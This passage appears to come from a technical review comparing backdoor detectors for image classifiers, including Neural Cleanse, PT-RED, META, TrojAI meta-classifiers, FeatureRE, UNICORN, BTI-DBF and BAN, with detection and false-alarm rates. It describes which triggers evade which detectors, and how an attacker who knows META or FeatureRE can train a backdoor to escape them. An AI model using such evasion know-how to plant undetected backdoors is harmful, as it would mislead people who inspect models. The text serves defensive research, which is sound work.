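For Neural Cleanse on single pixels in *MM-BD*, $\hat p = 11/30$ and $n = 30$, which gives an interval from 22% to 54%. The ± values printed beside the paper's rates can't replace this calculation because they describe the spread of individual yes-or-no outcomes. For a rate of 36.7%, that spread is about 48 percentage points, while the standard error of the rate is about 9 points.

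The 50 runs in the study by Yang and colleagues aren't independent, because the five runs on each model test the same backdoor. It is safer to treat the 100% result as ten successes out of ten, which gives an interval of 72% to 100%. This doesn't overlap with the interval for *MM-BD*. If the 30 outcomes in *MM-BD* also came from only ten models, its interval would widen to 15% to 66%, which is still too low to overlap. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference for the single-pixel trigger. It is a more plausible explanation for the blended trigger, where the same calculations give intervals of 19% to 51% and 51% to 95%, which meet at 51%.

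### What else differed

The triggers themselves were the same, but the poisoning rates weren't. For the all-to-one attacks, the stated numbers amount to the following, counting against 50,000 training images:

| Trigger | Altered images in *MM-BD* | Altered images in Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 500 | 50 |
| Chessboard | 2,000 | 250 |
| 1-pixel | 1,000 | 250 |
| Blend | 1,000 | 2,500 |

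A lower poisoning rate should make a backdoor harder to detect, so it can't explain why Neural Cleanse did much better on single-pixel triggers with a quarter as many altered images. The higher rate might have helped it detect the all-to-one blended trigger. But both studies used about 1,000 images for the one-to-one blended attack, and Neural Cleanse found 60% of those attacks in one study and three of ten in the other.

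For each of the four all-to-one attacks in the table, both studies report the same average attack success rate and the same average accuracy on clean images, to two decimal places. For BadNet, for instance, both give 99.92% and 91.59%. Separately trained models would hardly ever match this closely, particularly since the stated training lasted 60 passes through the data in one study and 100 in the other. Success rates of 99.9% for two of the triggers also look high for attacks with the lowest poisoning rate that gives about 90% success.

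Yang and colleagues may have reused the earlier models, in which case the disagreement must come from how the two teams ran Neural Cleanse. They may instead have reused only the earlier figures, which would leave the true success rates of those four attacks unknown. Their one-to-one figures don't match those in *MM-BD*, so the one-to-one models are presumably new. The results disagree there too, with Neural Cleanse finding the single pixel in 78% of runs, against two of ten models in the earlier study.

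The detector's threshold could also explain the difference. In the earlier version of *MM-BD*, Wang and colleagues found that the usual threshold of 2 on the anomaly index produced many false alarms, so they adjusted it for each dataset. Yang and colleagues kept the default. A stricter threshold would miss triggers with a moderate index, which could include single pixels and blended patches. However, the final version of *MM-BD* describes Neural Cleanse as using the usual 5% significance level and reports almost the same results. The threshold therefore doesn't explain the difference either, unless Wang and colleagues were still adjusting it.

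The remaining explanation is the search itself. Neural Cleanse's results depend on the weight it gives to mask size, how that weight changes during the search, and when the search stops. Xiang and colleagues had already found that its false alarms depend heavily on its settings. TABOR's results also suggest that the search matters, since it uses the same mask and pattern formula as Neural Cleanse and found 15 of 20 single-pixel triggers in *MM-BD*. The formula can evidently represent these triggers well enough, and whether the optimiser finds them seems to depend on details that neither study isolates.

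Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), who are outside the group, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences in *SoK* and ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. They found that the defences' effectiveness varied substantially with the setup. They also criticise biased choices of settings and a lack of information about how defences behave without an attack.

### Reading the rates against false alarms

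In the final version of *MM-BD*, Neural Cleanse flagged about 43% of clean CIFAR-10 models. A detection counts as a success only if it also identifies the right target class, so if false alarms fell evenly on the ten classes, lucky guesses would account for about 4% of models. Neural Cleanse's detection rate of 36.7% on single pixels is well above that. PT-RED flagged a quarter of the clean models in the paper's earlier version, so its 13.3% on BadNet patches is closer to what lucky guesses could produce.

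The false alarms matter much more to an inspector who doesn't know which models have backdoors. If 100 of 1,000 models had a BadNet backdoor, then at the rates in *MM-BD*, Neural Cleanse would flag about 97 of them. It would also flag about 387 of the 900 clean models, so about four in five flagged models would be clean.

On these figures, passing Neural Cleanse is also hardly evidence against a single-pixel backdoor. A clean model passes about 57% of the time, and up to 63% of models with a single-pixel backdoor might pass. The true share could be lower because the published misses include models that the detector flagged with the wrong target class, which an inspector who rejects every flagged model would catch. Neither study reports those models separately.

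PT-RED raised no false alarms on 25 clean classifiers in its original experiments, but surprisingly, it flagged five of 20 in *MM-BD* and 38% of runs in the later study. The team of Yang, Miller and Kesidis overlaps with the one that developed PT-RED, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the difference. The classifiers differ between the studies, and a null distribution that fits one set of clean models may fit another badly.

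### Warps, input-dependent triggers and quantisation

Neural Cleanse and PT-RED have no formula for the WaNet, input-aware or Bpp triggers, and on CIFAR-10 each detector found each trigger in fewer than half the runs. Bpp was the hardest to find; Neural Cleanse never found it, and PT-RED found it in at most 10% of runs.

The low poisoning rates contributed to these misses. Yang and colleagues show that raising the rate to 10% made the same attacks much easier for MM-BD to find, but they didn't repeat the test with Neural Cleanse or PT-RED. We therefore can't tell how much of the failure is due to the embedding and how much to a weak backdoor signal.

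The results on GTSRB were very different. At the same 1% poisoning rate, Neural Cleanse found Bpp in every run, and PT-RED found it in 92% of runs. Neural Cleanse found WaNet in 72% of runs, and PT-RED found it in 80%. With 43 classes to choose from, lucky guesses can't explain these rates. The input-aware trigger remained hard to detect. Neural Cleanse found it in 10% of runs, and PT-RED found it in none.

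So a search can find a trigger that its formula can't reproduce. The network may have learned a simpler pattern that accompanies quantisation or warping, which a patch or a perturbation can imitate. Nguyen and Tran saw networks learn pixel-level artefacts instead of a warp, and the same may have happened here, but Yang and colleagues don't test this.

The advantage doesn't hold on TinyImageNet, where the researchers used 40 of the 200 classes. Neural Cleanse found 38% of WaNet attacks, 30% of Bpp attacks and no input-aware attacks. PT-RED found 28% of WaNet attacks, no Bpp attacks and 14% of input-aware attacks. The researchers used one network design for these three attacks on all three datasets and other designs for the simpler patch, additive and blended attacks, so differences in detection between the two groups may be partly due to the network rather than the trigger.

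### Attacks with a single source class

*MM-BD* gives the better comparison of one source class with several, because the researchers used the same number of altered images for both. Across the five triggers, Neural Cleanse found 33 of 50 attacks with nine source classes and 26 with one. The number found fell from 36 to 28 for ABS and from 37 to 24 for TABOR. It hardly changed for PT-RED, which searches each pair of classes separately and found 28 attacks with nine source classes and 25 with one.

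The chessboard accounts for most of the drop for Neural Cleanse, from ten models to four. Neural Cleanse's assumptions about the embedding and the source classes are both wrong for those models, and it had many misses only when both were wrong. It detected every chessboard when there were nine source classes, and 17 of 20 opaque patches when there was one.

Yang and colleagues also found that Neural Cleanse did worse on one-to-one chessboard, single-pixel and blended attacks, while PT-RED's detection rates on the same triggers stayed the same. But they also changed the poisoning rates. The single-pixel attack, for instance, used six times as many altered images with one source class as with nine.

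Collateral damage helps explain why Neural Cleanse finds one-to-one attacks at all. The BadNet trigger moved 54% of images from classes the attacker hadn't touched, and the chessboard trigger moved 58%. With the source class included, each trigger moved about 60% of the images that Neural Cleanse pools. The search has a 99% target, so the optimiser presumably finds a stronger or slightly different version of the trigger that works on the rest. WaNet and Bpp moved only 4% and 3% of images from untouched classes, and Neural Cleanse found neither.

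Collateral damage only partly explains whether Neural Cleanse finds a trigger. On GTSRB, Yang and colleagues ran attacks with seven source classes. The single-pixel trigger moved 86% of images from the other classes to the target class, compared with 11% for the blended trigger, yet Neural Cleanse found the single-pixel trigger in 40% of runs and the blended trigger in 60%.

### How far the CIFAR-10 results carry over

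Neural Cleanse did better on chessboards than on patches when both teams tested it on GTSRB. Wang and colleagues report that it found nine of ten chessboards but only two of ten single-colour patches, the kind of trigger it was designed to detect. In the later study, it found 90% of all-to-one chessboards and 72% of BadNet patches. In both studies, it also flagged over a third of the clean models. Neither paper explains why it did better on chessboards, but the results show that a detector does not always do best on the embedding it assumes.

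ABS's results varied even more between datasets. On CIFAR-100, it found two of ten single-pixel triggers and nine of ten patches of each kind, with no false alarms on ten clean models. On GTSRB, it found nine of ten single-pixel triggers and four of ten single-colour patches. On TinyImageNet, it found only two of ten BadNet patches. That attack had few source classes, and Wang and colleagues gave ABS one clean image per class on all three datasets. The pooling of classes or the shortage of images may therefore have mattered as much as the trigger.

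PT-RED's weakness against patches persists outside CIFAR-10 but is less severe. The TinyImageNet test is the most useful because PT-RED raised no false alarms in 50 runs. It found 88% of all-to-one chessboards and 40% of BadNet patches. On GTSRB, it found 78% and 44%, but it also flagged clean models in 58% of runs.

These differences are a reason not to generalise from CIFAR-10, although much of the field does. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences they reviewed were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They add that most evaluations use simple, visible patches.

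Neural Cleanse can detect a chessboard, but it doesn't detect every faint pattern that covers the whole image. *Checkerboard* (2026) tests it on a dense additive trigger of low amplitude and reports anomaly indices of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on a 100-class set of ImageNet photographs, both far below the threshold of 2. The paper attributes this to the penalty on mask size, which favours small, localised triggers. That can't be a sufficient explanation, because Neural Cleanse found every all-to-one chessboard on CIFAR-10 in the two Penn State studies despite the same penalty.

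How the attacker poisoned the data may also matter. In a clean-label attack such as *Checkerboard*, the attacker alters images but keeps their correct labels. Yang and colleagues tested a different clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse missed it in all 50 runs, and PT-RED found it in 10%.

DeBackdoor also missed this trigger, even when it assumed the right embedding. This detector builds candidate triggers from templates without using gradients, and *Checkerboard* tests it in a mode that assumes a faint additive trigger. For the true target class, DeBackdoor's best candidate succeeded on 7% of images on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on the ImageNet set, and it judged both models clean.

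## Detectors trained on collections of backdoored models

An inspector can look for backdoors without reconstructing a trigger by training many example models, some clean and some backdoored, and then training a classifier, called a meta-classifier, to tell the two groups apart. But the inspector has to choose which triggers to plant in the example models, so the method still depends on an assumption about how triggers are embedded. That assumption is now in the training collection instead of the search formula.

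### META: ten tuned queries

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) developed a detector of this kind, MNTD, in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*. Later comparisons often call it META. It works in four steps.

First, the inspector trains example models, called shadow models, on the same task as the suspect model. Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean models, which differed only in their random starting weights, and 2,048 backdoored ones. For each backdoored model, they randomly drew a mask, a pattern, an opacity, a target class and a poisoning rate between 5% and 50%, then embedded the trigger with the blending formula, in which full opacity gives patch replacement. For image tasks, about a fifth of the triggers covered the whole image at 5% to 20% opacity. The rest were squares of 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels. A quarter of the squares were opaque, and the others had 20% to 50% opacity.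 Each pixel of a pattern got its own random value, so the patterns were all noise.

Second, the inspector runs $k$ query images $X=\{x_1,\dots,x_k\}$ through each shadow model $f_i$ and joins the outputs into one list,

$$R_i(X)=\big[f_i(x_1),\dots,f_i(x_k)\big].$$

With ten queries and ten classes, each model becomes a list of 100 numbers.

Third, a small two-layer network learns to turn each list into a score. Training adjusts both the network's weights $\theta$ and the pixels of the queries:

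$$\min_{X,\theta}\ \sum_i \ell\big(\mathrm{META}(R_i(X);\theta),\,b_i\big),$$

where $b_i$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. The queries start as random noise. Because every step from query to score is differentiable, the optimiser can work backwards through the shadow models and change the queries so that the two groups respond to them differently.

Finally, the inspector runs the ten tuned queries through the suspect model and reads the score. This step needs only the model's outputs, not its weights.

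Training the shadow models takes nearly all of META's time. For handwritten digits, training took about 14 hours, after which META needed under three milliseconds to inspect each suspect model. Neural Cleanse took 57 seconds per model, so META would save time only when inspecting more than about 860 models trained for the same task.

The shadow models don't have to be accurate classifiers. Xu and colleagues trained them on 2% of the training data, or about 100 images per class for CIFAR-10. On that dataset, the shadow models reached 39% accuracy, compared with 61% for the models being inspected.

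Xu and colleagues measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10, META reached 92% for patches and 95% for patterns blended over the whole image. A version trained only on clean shadow models reached 64% and 74% for the same two attacks, and on some other tasks it did no better than guessing. META therefore depends heavily on its examples of backdoors.

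### Which triggers the examples cover

Xu and colleagues say META makes no assumption about the attack strategy, and they tested it on attacks missing from its training collection. For patches in shapes such as an apple, a heart or a diagonal line, the AUC on CIFAR-10 was between 89% and 98%. For all-to-all attacks it was 99%, compared with 52% for Neural Cleanse. META also detected two attacks that plant a backdoor without poisoning the training set in the usual way, with AUCs of 99% and 93%.

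These tests varied the trigger's shape, the attacker's goal and the method of planting the backdoor, but every trigger was still a pattern placed in a fixed region of the image, not an added perturbation or a warp.

The detector comparison in *MM-BD* included additive triggers. Wang and colleagues trained META with its official code and ran it on their CIFAR-10 models. The last column of the table below compares each trigger with the collection that Xu and colleagues describe.

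| Trigger | Detected, nine source classes | Detected, one source class | Closest examples in META's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (opaque 3 by 3 noise patch) | 83.3% | 83.3% | The same kind of patch |
| Blend (3 by 3 noise patch at 20% opacity) | 86.7% | 76.7% | Similar patches at 20% to 50% opacity |
| Unicolor (opaque 3 by 3 patch of one colour) | 30.0% | 30.0% | Opaque patches, but only of noise |
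| Chessboard (additive) | 60.0% | 76.7% | Faint noise blended over the whole image |
| 1-pixel (additive) | 6.7% | 10.0% | Noise patches of at least 2 by 2 pixels |

META also flagged 26.7% of the clean models. This false-alarm rate is higher than the rate at which it flagged models with a single-pixel backdoor, and close to the 30% of models with single-colour patch backdoors that it flagged. META doesn't name a target class, so Wang and colleagues presumably counted any flag on a backdoored model as a success, which is more lenient than their rule for the other detectors.

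They explain these results by saying that META is designed for patches and blended triggers and doesn't address additive ones. That explanation fits the single pixel, but META found most of the chessboards, which are additive, and missed most of the single-colour patches, which its formula covers. The BadNet and single-colour attacks used the same patch size, embedding function and number of altered images, and differed mainly in the pattern. The formula's coverage of single-colour patches is of little use because the collection contained only noise, and the program almost never draws anything like a single colour.

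Other gaps in the collection did no visible harm. META's shadow models all had triggers that worked on every class, yet META detected attacks with one source class about as well as attacks with nine. It's hard to know in advance which gaps will matter for a meta-classifier, whereas an inspector using Neural Cleanse can at least calculate which triggers the formula can imitate and how large they would measure.

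META took 32 hours in this test, and Wang and colleagues didn't run it on their other datasets because it required too much computation. They say it needs 10,000 clean images per class, but CIFAR-10 has only 6,000 per class, so 10,000 may be the total across all classes.

### Looking at the weights directly

A meta-classifier can also use a model's weights, without running the model on any image. Reese and colleagues describe several such methods from TrojAI. The simplest summarizes the weights of each layer, or of each channel within a layer, with numbers such as the minimum, maximum, mean, spread and various norms. It can also compute the singular values of the weights arranged as a matrix, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns from labelled models which combinations of these numbers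 indicate a backdoor.

Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so weights in the same position in two models need not correspond. Summary numbers avoid this problem, and another TrojAI method handles it by sorting the weights before comparing them.

In seven later TrojAI rounds, the weight statistics gave AUCs from 0.72 to 0.99, with the highest for malware detection and reinforcement learning. Object detection, the only image task among the seven, had an AUC of 0.75 and took about 34 hours for the whole set of models, while each of the other rounds took less than an hour.

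Detection also got worse as models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many slight changes, while a small one needs larger, more noticeable changes. Larger models also yield more features, so the detector needs more example models to avoid overfitting. The researchers caution that the comparison mixes different architectures.

This method's classifier learns only the traces left by the attacks in its training collection, so a new embedding can still evade it, even though the method does not refer to an embedding function.

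### TrojAI: models from another round

Reese and colleagues tested how closely TrojAI's detectors were tied to the example models released for their own round. They ran the detectors submitted to the image-classification rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 (rounds 2, 3 and 4) on the models from all three rounds. They scored the detectors by cross-entropy, which is about 0.69 for a detector that always outputs 50% and lower for a better one.

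Several detectors did well only on their own round. One team's round 3 detectors worked well on round 3 models but poorly on models from rounds 2 and 4. Another team's round 4 detectors didn't generalize to the two earlier rounds. A third team's detectors became more general over time, and some of its round 4 entries also did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3. That team included Purdue University, whose researchers worked on trigger inversion for image classifiers, so its success may be weak evidence about meta-classifiers. The rounds also differed in more than their triggers, so these results don't isolate the effect of embedding mismatch.

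Even within round 4, the detectors often did better on the released models than on hidden ones. The Purdue team's second, third and fourth entries scored very well on the models used to train them and poorly on the hidden ones. Its fifth entry did worse on the training models but improved enough on the hidden ones to meet the programme's target.

Reese and colleagues then examined which hidden models the better detectors got wrong. For each detector, they fitted a decision tree to predict its mistakes from the inspected model's properties. In round 11, held in September 2022, the analysis covered 96 detectors from six teams and 216 models, with an average AUC of 0.924.

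Detection accuracy depended heavily on the type of trigger. It fell by more than 20% on backdoored models without an "Instagram" filter among their triggers. Coloured polygons and filters applied to only part of the image were harder to detect than filters over the whole image. One would expect the opposite from a search for a compact patch. Reese and colleagues don't separate the detectors by method here, but the result shows that a trigger designed to escape one family of detectors can be easy for another to detect.

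The detectors were also less accurate on models with fewer than 15 classes (76%) than on the others (87%). One team correctly classified 95% of the ResNet-50 models but only 67% of the MobileNet models.

Some of these patterns didn't hold across rounds. In round 4, the hard cases were backdoored models with low accuracy, while in round 11 they were models with high accuracy. The round 4 analysis is also inconsistent about the share of the data that carries the trigger. According to its discussion, detection gets harder as this share rises, but its conclusion lists low shares among the hard cases. Reese and colleagues tried running older detectors on the round 11 models to see what had changed, but an update to the PyTorch software library prevented the detectors from loading them.

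### Near-perfect scores on known attacks

*Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (November 2026) reports more favourable results. Its method represents each classifier as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as the connections between them. A second network passes information along the connections, merges each layer into a single point, and then passes information along the much smaller graph. The second network's output doesn't depend on the order of the neurons.

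The backdoored collection contains 200 ResNet-18 models for each of three attacks on CIFAR-10: an opaque white 3 by 3 patch (BadNets), the same patch at 20% opacity (Blended), and warping (WaNet). Each backdoored model has a clean twin with the same architecture, training settings and random seed, so the two differ only in their training data. Each pair stays together in either the detector's training set or its test set, which prevents the detector from recognising a model by its settings.

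| Detector | BadNets (AUC) | Blended (AUC) | WaNet (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple weight statistics | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Graph network without merging | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| Best network with merging | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse and PT-RED found WaNet in fewer than half the runs, though those runs used lower poisoning rates. Here, even simple weight statistics identified WaNet almost perfectly. A meta-classifier can evidently learn to detect a trigger that neither search formula can reproduce, if its training set includes models with that trigger.

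The study trains and tests one detector per attack, and another on all three attacks together, so it never tests a detector on an attack type absent from its training. Every BadNets model uses a white patch in the corner of the image as its trigger, so the detector may have learned the traces of that patch and not those of patches in general. The poisoning rates run from 5% to 50%, as in META's collection, but Yang and colleagues planted a working BadNet trigger at a rate of 0.1%, by altering 50 images.

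### Would a broader collection be enough?

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't cover every trigger, but say that an inspector can add new types to the collection. This is easier than adding them to trigger inversion. To plant a warp in a shadow model, for example, the inspector only has to apply it to images, while trigger inversion has to find the right warp by optimisation. The WaNet results suggest that the added examples can work very well.

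But a detector can still miss kinds of trigger it trained on. The graph network without merging did no better than guessing on Blended and WaNet, although it had trained on both. The collection also needs variety within each type, as the single-colour patches showed, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings they studied in round 4 allowed about 900 million different models, of which they could analyse about 300. Even a simple TrojAI image classifier took 5 to 10 hours to train on an A100, a powerful graphics processor. At that speed, training a collection as large as META's would take one A100 more than two years. Xu and colleagues did get good results with only 256 shadow models, but on the kinds of trigger the collection already contained.

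A broader collection also doesn't stop an attacker who has a copy of the detector. Xu and colleagues showed that such an attacker can add META's score to the training objective and evade detection every time, with almost no loss of accuracy or attack success. Their countermeasure gives the meta-classifier random weights that the attacker can't know and tunes only the queries. On CIFAR-10, its AUC against this kind of attacker was 95% for patches and 76% for blended triggers.

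The most direct test of the reply would be to leave one embedding out of the collection and see whether the detector still finds it. Xu and colleagues held out network architectures but not embeddings. They trained on five architectures, tested on a sixth, and got AUCs of 81% to 90%. The closest substitute for embeddings is the comparison in *MM-BD*, where META's detection rate for the two additive triggers, both missing from its collection, ranged from 7% to 77%.

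## Searching in the network's internal features

Trigger inversion needs a formula for the embedding, and a meta-classifier needs examples of it. Several newer detectors try to avoid both requirements by searching inside the network. Layer by layer, the network turns an image's pixels into features, which are the activations (output values) of its internal neurons. A patch and a warp change the pixels in different ways, but both must make the last layers choose the target class. The two triggers may therefore have similar effects on the features in the later layers. If they do, an inspector could search for those effects without knowing how the attacker put the trigger into the image.

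### The trace that different triggers may share

A trigger usually works whatever else the picture shows. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) reason that the features carrying the trigger must therefore decide the prediction, whatever values the other features have. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, including a patch, a colour filter, a warp and input-aware triggers. In the last convolutional layer, they identified the 3% of neurons most important to each backdoor. The combined activation of these neurons was similar for most triggered images, but not for clean ones. The researchers therefore describe triggered images as lying on a hyperplane in feature space, a flat surface where some coordinates are fixed and the others can vary.

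The researchers chose the neurons using triggered images, which an inspector doesn't have, so the result shows that such neurons exist but not that a search can find them.

The same group later tested the idea more directly in *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023). In a network with a patch backdoor, they kept the activations most sensitive to the trigger and replaced the others with values from 100 random clean images. The network still predicted the target class 95.32% of the time.

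### FeatureRE: overwriting features instead of pixels

FeatureRE, the detector from the 2022 paper, splits the network into a first part $A$, which turns an image into features, and a second part $B$, which turns features into class probabilities. For a suspected target class $t$, it solves

$$\min_{F,\,m}\ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\ell\Big(t,\;B\big((1-m)\odot A(x)+m\odot u\big)\Big)$$

subject to

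$$\lVert F(x)-x\rVert\le\tau_1,\qquad \operatorname{std}\big(m\odot A(F(x))\big)\le\tau_2,\qquad \lVert m\rVert\le\tau_3 .$$

The expression inside $B$ overwrites the features under the mask $m$ with the pattern $u$, which is patch replacement applied to features instead of pixels. Optimising $u$ without constraints might give values that no image can produce. FeatureRE therefore also trains a network $F$ that alters images, and sets $u$ to the average masked features of the altered images.

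The three limits express the method's assumptions. The altered image must stay close to the original. On CIFAR-10, the default limit allows a uniform change of about 20 brightness levels across the whole image. The masked features must be nearly the same for all altered images (the hyperplane condition), and the mask may cover at most 5% of the features. Within these limits, $F$ can add a patch, warp the image or shift its colours.

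FeatureRE reports a backdoor if overwriting the features makes the network classify more than 80% of the images as the suspected class. The threshold is fixed, so the method doesn't need an outlier test across classes.

Wang and colleagues trained 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 models for each of four attacks and tested their detector, FeatureRE, on them with ten clean images per class. It detected all 20 models with patch triggers, 18 of the 20 with colour filters, 18 with warps and 19 with input-aware triggers, and it wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models. On the same backdoored models, K-Arm, which searches for patches, detected all 20 with patches but only nine with warps, two with input-aware triggers and none with colour filters.

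An attacker who controls training can weaken the trace. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the trigger's features from acting independently of the others, FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The attack also lowered the model's accuracy on clean images from 94.3% to 87.4%, which a buyer might notice.

### UNICORN: learning where the attacker put the trigger

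UNICORN starts from the observation that a trigger may be a simple pattern in some other representation of the image. It describes a triggered image as

$$\tilde{x}=\phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x)+m\odot u\big),$$

where $\phi$ converts pixels into the other representation and $\phi^{-1}$ converts them back. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is the formula for patches and blends. For a warp or a colour filter, the inspector doesn't know $\phi$, so UNICORN trains one network to approximate it and another to approximate its inverse, while also optimising the mask and the pattern.

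Such a flexible formula needs tight limits. Converting an image to the new representation and back must nearly reproduce it. The mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation, and the triggered image must score at least 0.85 on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. The last limit uses the shared trace by requiring that the trigger's features still produce the target class when the remaining features come from other images. Without this requirement, the average success rate of the recovered triggers fell from 94% to 65%.

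The requirement alone barely helped a pixel search, though. When Wang and colleagues added it to Neural Cleanse and tested the combination on a colour filter, detection accuracy rose from 52.5% to 55%.

UNICORN flags a model if the recovered trigger for any class works on more than 90% of images. In the researchers' own detection test, it flagged 19 of 20 models with patch triggers, all 20 with colour filters and 18 of 20 with warps. It also wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models. The patch and filter attacks altered 5% of the training images.

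Across eight attacks and nine network designs, the triggers UNICORN recovered sent an average of 95.60% of images to the target class. Reese and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that UNICORN is general and robust. But it comes only from backdoored models, so it doesn't measure how often UNICORN would find an equally successful "trigger" in a clean one.

### BTI-DBF: starting from the clean features

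Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, identify the features that the network uses for clean images and treat the rest as possible backdoor features. Their method, BTI-DBF, first looks for a mask $m$ that solves

$$\min_{m}\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(y,\,B(A(x)\odot m)\big)-\ell\big(y,\,B(A(x)\odot(1-m))\big)\Big],$$

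where $y$ is the correct class. The first term is small if the masked features are enough to classify the image correctly. The second rewards the optimiser if the remaining features lead to wrong answers.

The method then trains a generator $G$, a network that turns a clean image into a triggered one:

$$\min_{G}\sum_{x}\Big[\lVert(A(x)-A(G(x)))\odot m\rVert-\lVert(A(x)-A(G(x)))\odot(1-m)\rVert\Big].$$

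The generator has to preserve the clean features while changing the others as much as possible, with a limit on how much the image itself may change. Neither step uses a target class, so BTI-DBF needs one search instead of one per class. The researchers report that training takes about 60 seconds, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time.

The method is designed mainly to remove backdoors and clean inputs. *Author Response (Reviewer pvdL)*, a page of replies to the paper's reviewers, defines "detection success rate" as how often a method finds the correct target label. This rate is useful for repairing a backdoored model, but it doesn't measure whether the method can recognise a clean one. A reviewer doubted that the features of a chessboard trigger would separate from clean features. The researchers responded with a test in which their repair cut the chessboard trigger's attack success rate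 from 100% to 0%. The same repair cut a blended trigger's rate from 97% to 8%.

### BAN: disturbing the weights

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, don't reconstruct a triggered image at all. They change the network's weights slightly so that it makes as many mistakes as possible on clean images, and then look at which mistakes it makes. If $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases (constants added inside each neuron), BAN solves

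$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi}\ \sum_{(x,y)}\ell\big(y,\,f(x;\,(1+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b)\big),$$

with a limit of 0.3 on the size of $\delta$ and $\xi$ for CIFAR-10. In a clean network, the mistakes should spread over many classes. A backdoored network already contains a shortcut to the target class, and the disturbance tends to activate it, so many mistakes land in that class.

The results varied considerably between runs, so the researchers added a feature mask like the one in BTI-DBF. They find the mask on the original network, run clean images through the disturbed one, and pass on only the features that the mask leaves out. If the resulting errors concentrate in one class, BAN reports a backdoor. In a small four-layer network with a patch backdoor, 3,607 of 5,000 clean images were assigned to the target class, compared with 419 in a clean network.

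### Six detectors on the same models

To compare these methods, Xu and colleagues trained 20 CIFAR-10 models for each of five attacks, plus 20 clean ones. The table gives the number of ResNet-18 models each detector flagged. It shows BTI-DBF in its original form and with a repair from the *BAN* paper.

| Models (20 of each) | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF, original | BTI-DBF, repaired | BAN |
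|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 20 | 14 | 18 | 5 | 18 | 20 |
| Blend | 20 | 20 | 19 | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| WaNet (warping) | 11 | 15 | 20 | 7 | 18 | 20 |
| Input-aware | 0 | 15 | 11 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Bpp (quantisation) | 0 | 12 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Clean | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neural Cleanse found every BadNets and blended model but no input-aware or Bpp model. The original BTI-DBF found all the Bpp models, a quarter of the BadNets models and none of the blended ones. FeatureRE missed six of the patches, the simplest triggers in the test, although it had found all 20 in its developers' experiment with the same network design and poisoning rate. A feature search can therefore miss backdoors that a pixel search finds.

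BAN did best overall, and across three network designs it raised no false alarms on 60 clean models. But its developers ran the comparison, and they had to change the settings of two rivals. With its default settings, FeatureRE didn't work even on BadNets, so the developers loosened its limits. UNICORN's default settings produced triggers so powerful that they misled every model, including the clean ones, so the developers adjusted its limits too. The six false alarms in the table remained after that adjustment.

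### Do patches leave weaker features?

Xu and colleagues say the patches were missed because BadNets and blended triggers leave less prominent features than the more advanced attacks. As evidence, they measured the network's loss when it could use only the features outside the feature mask. A high loss means that these features mislead the network, as backdoor features should.

The original BTI-DBF objective can reach a good value by putting almost every feature into the mask. The network then classifies clean images correctly with the masked features, and almost no features remain outside the mask. With so few features, a ten-class network can only guess, and uniform guesses give a loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. The objective therefore rewards the optimiser as if the remaining features were misleading, when hardly any remain. A full mask is also useless to the trigger generator because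 it leaves no backdoor features to change.

The fix is to add a penalty on the mask's size, $\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$, to the objective. The next table shows its effect on one set of models. "Mask size" is the sum of the mask's values as a share of the maximum possible sum, 8,192. "Loss" is the loss on the features outside the mask.

| Attack | Mask size without penalty | Loss without penalty | Mask size with penalty | Loss with penalty |
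|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98% | 2.17 | 28% | 0.26 |
| Blend | 99% | 2.22 | 25% | 0.20 |
| WaNet | 94% | 2.39 | 90% | 2.34 |
| Input-aware | 96% | 2.25 | 96% | 2.25 |
| Bpp | 89% | 2.78 | 87% | 2.80 |

For BadNets, the high loss disappears once the penalty has shrunk the mask. The features outside the mask still classify most clean images correctly, so any trace of the backdoor among them is too weak to cause widespread errors. For Bpp, the loss stays at 2.80, which is worse than guessing, so the few features outside the mask push images towards wrong classes. The results for WaNet and input-aware triggers are harder to interpret because their masks stay almost full even with the penalty, and their losses are close to those expected with no features left.

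The mask is very sensitive to $\lambda$. In one of the paper's examples, it was 96% full at $\lambda = 0.7$ and 7% full at $\lambda = 0.8$. BAN uses 0.75.

The weak features may also be due less to patches than to how the model was trained. When the researchers raised the poisoning rate for BadNets from 5% to 10%, the loss outside the mask rose from 0.35 to 2.06, close to the value for input-aware triggers. At 50% it reached 4.27. The BadNets and blended attacks in the comparison only poisoned the data, at a rate of 5%, whereas in the WaNet, input-aware and Bpp attacks the attacker also controls training. An attacker with that control may leave stronger features regardless of how the trigger is embedded.

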